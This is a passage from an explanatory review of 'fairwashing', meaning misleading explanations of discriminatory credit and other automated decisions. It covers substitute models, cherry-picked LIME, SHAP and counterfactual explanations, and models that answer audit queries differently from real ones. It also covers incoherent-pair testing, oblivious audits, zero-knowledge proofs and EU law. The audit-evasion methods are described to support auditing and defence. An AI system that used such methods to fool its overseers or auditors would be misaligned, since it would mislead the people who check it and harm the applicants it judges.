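Testing on people whom the company didn't have in mind would fail to expose most of the substitutes in the 2021 experiments, because they were about as fair and as accurate for new people as for the original group. The 2019 experiments had found slightly lower agreement on new people.

Many substitutes also matched models other than the one they imitated, so a company could keep its explanation after updating its model. In one example, a substitute agreed with the neural network it imitated 95% of the time and with three other models 93% to 95% of the time. However, that substitute had to be only slightly fairer than the real models, because its gap in false positives had to stay below 0.05 and theirs was 0.06.

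Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that high agreement is no evidence of an honest explanation. They suggest calculating how fair a substitute can be at a given level of agreement. If very fair and very unfair substitutes both agree with the model 95% of the time, an auditor learns nothing about the model's fairness from seeing one of them.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes AXE, a different score for explanations. In a repeat of the attack that used disguised models against LIME and SHAP, AXE always ranked the explanation that named the discriminatory feature above those that named a harmless one. Each explanation in this test named only one important feature, so real explanations may be harder to rank.

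### Why a single explanation can't expose a lie

Le Merrer and Trédan compare a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes. A rejected guest can check that they are wearing those shoes, but not whether the bouncer admits other people in the same shoes.

They prove that a user who receives one decision and one explanation can't detect such a lie. Suppose a model uses a forbidden feature and rejects an applicant. The company can always invent a second model that ignores the feature and also rejects this applicant, and then explain the second model truthfully. Such models are easy to find. With two possible decisions, exactly half of all models that ignore the forbidden feature would reject this applicant. For a decision tree, the company only has to remove the branching points that use the forbidden feature and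 keep the branch the applicant followed.

To expose the lie, a user needs to find two people who differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions, which Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair. At least one such pair must exist if the model uses a forbidden feature, but finding it may take many attempts. The researchers trained 30 small neural networks on the German loan records, replaced forbidden features in some records with those of other applicants, and counted how often the decision changed. From this they calculated how many pairs a user would have to test to have a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one.

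If a share p of pairs is incoherent, n random pairs reveal at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The last column applies this formula to the average rates. The researchers' own numbers are higher, possibly because the rate varied a lot between networks.

| Feature changed | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed, as reported | Pairs needed, from the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 245 |
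| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,703 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four at once | 4.25% | 160 | 106 |

By either calculation, an applicant who must submit a new loan application for each test has no realistic chance. The bank could also limit queries or block anyone who sends suspiciously similar ones. But a regulator with automatic access to the model could easily test 2,555 pairs, so the result is a much stronger argument against relying on individual complaints than against audits.

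An auditor who finds no incoherent pair can't rule out discrimination. The test also misses indirect discrimination, for example through a postcode that is closely correlated with race.

### When provider and recipient want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are useful only when everyone involved wants the same thing. The maker of a skin cancer detection tool and the doctors who use it both want it to work, so the maker has a reason to provide the most helpful explanation. A bank and an applicant it rejects have opposed interests, so the bank, which chooses the explanation, has a reason to pick one that serves its own.

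The bank can exploit this without falsifying anything, because many different explanations of the same decision are defensible. Bordt and colleagues show this with ordinary methods and public datasets. The bank can pick among methods that disagree, and it can also choose the reference data for SHAP, which could move almost all the importance from one feature to another. On the German loan data, each applicant had more than 100 counterfactual explanations, which have the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher". A bank that wants to avoid a lawsuit would pick one that mentions income. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies this kind of selection and warns that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing in general.

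The bank also chooses the model. Two models that made predictions about diabetes patients agreed in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they agreed. In another experiment, researchers trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random labels. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank's explanations add nothing to an audit, even when the examiner is independent. An examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test its decisions for discrimination directly. Without that access, there is no way to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model.

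The best reply is that the problem comes from letting the bank choose how to explain its decisions, and a regulator could take away that choice. The law could prescribe one method, its settings and the reference data, and require the bank to prove that it had followed them. Explanations would then still be useful to applicants, because a test of thousands of decisions may show that a bank treats women unfairly on average but doesn't tell a particular woman what to contest or change. These rules would work against a bank that compares several explanations and sends the most convenient one, but less well against a bank that compares several equally accurate models and deploys the one whose explanations look most innocent.

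Testing a model's decisions instead of relying on its explanations can miss unfair reasoning, according to Popoola and Sheppard (2026) in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. For example, two applicants from different groups might both get a loan even though the model penalised one of them more heavily for the same debt. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post-hoc explanations can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair, so such explanations can't fill this gap.

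Bordt and colleagues expected models with built-in explanations to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. By then, researchers had attacked the inputs of two such designs, including ProtoPNet. The later experiments with car prototypes and backdoors show that a dishonest supplier can manipulate built-in explanations too.

### Giving auditors access

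If a company's explanations aren't trustworthy, an auditor needs something else to examine. The least demanding option is black-box access, which lets the auditor submit inputs and see the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it provides evidence about the actual system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit needs more.

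*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far, though, when it says that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. A company that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them with a fairer model, just as a disguised model gives LIME and SHAP answers that hide its bias.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets someone fetch entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. The company has to label a large set of cases, and the auditor uses this technique to retrieve only some of the labels. Suppose a company needs to falsify a tenth of its answers to look fair. If it knows which 500 cases the auditor will use, it needs only 50 false answers. If those 500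 are hidden among 10,000, it has to falsify about 1,000, and someone might later compare any of these with the company's real decisions. The protocol therefore makes cheating riskier but not impossible, and someone still has to make that comparison.

Access to a company's data has a similar weakness if the company chooses what to share. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes ways to alter a dataset before an audit so that it appears to comply with a fairness standard, and statistical tests that may reveal the alteration. An auditor who collects cases independently avoids this particular trick.

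An auditor with full access to the code, training data and model can run the most powerful tests, such as checking how the company computed its explanations and retraining the model with other settings. But Bordt and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of staff and money, and may be practically impossible for a system built by a large team. Even then, the auditor would struggle to show that the company was wrong to choose one accurate model over another.

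### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Companies often refuse access to their models because they are trade secrets. With cryptography, an outsider can check an explanation without seeing the model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) designed one such system, *ExpProof*, in direct response to Bordt and colleagues. A bank using the system first publishes a commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the model's parameters but ties the bank to them, because no other parameters fit the same string.

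For each application, the bank then sends the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant verify that the bank ran the agreed computation on the committed model, without revealing the model. LIME depends on random samples, so a dishonest bank could keep drawing samples until it got the explanation it wanted. ExpProof prevents this by combining a random number that the bank committed to earlier with one that the applicant supplies.

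Fitting LIME's linear model inside a proof would be slow, so the bank fits it outside and proves only that the result is close to the best possible fit. In tests on three public datasets, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The models were very small, with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six trees, and LIME used only 300 samples. Each proof took almost five minutes for a version of LIME that first searches for the nearest input with a different decision.

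ExpProof stops a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, which rules out substitute models like LaundryML's. It also stops the bank from changing its settings between applicants. However, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, the proof is just as valid for a model that the bank has trained to discriminate while giving innocent explanations. A network that had learned to treat LIME's artificial queries differently would pass every check, because the bank would have used one model throughout and run LIME correctly.

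They suggest closing this gap with a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops one for XGBoost, the tree method that security companies use. The company proves that it trained the committed model with the standard algorithm on a committed dataset, so it can't have added a training goal that hides discrimination. The proof doesn't show that the data are genuine or representative. A bank could still add redundant columns to the data, or train several models correctly and commit to the one whose explanations it prefers.

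### Legal duties to explain

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the leasing association Leaseurope, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

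The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a bank buys a model with an explanation tool built by the supplier, it may pass on a misleading explanation in good faith.

It is unclear when this right starts to apply. The published text of Article 86 gives 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, left the Act's general starting date unchanged, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But it postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 can be read as already applying, because it gives individuals a right and doesn't set a requirement for building a system. A bank could argue that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules defining them don't apply until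 December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that it was unsettled whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and they expected the EU Court of Justice to decide. The Court did so in February 2025, in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data.

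A substitute model that played no part in the decision would seem to fail this requirement. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the ruling also requires it to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs both sides' interests. The court or authority could compare the explanation with the model, but only after somebody has brought a case.

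Article 86 doesn't specify an explanation method or a test for whether an explanation is faithful. The bank can therefore still largely choose how to explain its decisions, which is what worries Bordt and colleagues.

### The record of deployed systems

The researchers ran the fairwashing experiments on public datasets, using models they had trained themselves. The results show that a company could fairwash a model, but not that any company has done so.

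Le Merrer and Trédan cite one deployed system, Facebook's button that tells users why they are seeing an advertisement. Andreou and colleagues studied these explanations in 2018 and found them incomplete and sometimes misleading. They observed up to 893 features used to place advertisements, so any short explanation must omit nearly all of them. Their study shows that Facebook gave millions of people unreliable explanations, but not that it meant to deceive them.

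A lack of reported manipulation would be weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The people who receive explanations usually see only one each, which isn't enough to detect a lie, and the companies that could compare an explanation with the model have no reason to publish the result. Some manipulation also involves no false numbers. A bank could try several standard methods and send applicants the explanation that makes the bank look best, and an investigator with the full code might find only a defensible choice of software.

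There may also be few cases because companies have had little need to falsify explanations. A company that can satisfy the law with a vague explanation gains little from a false one, which could harm the company more if a court compared the explanation with the model.
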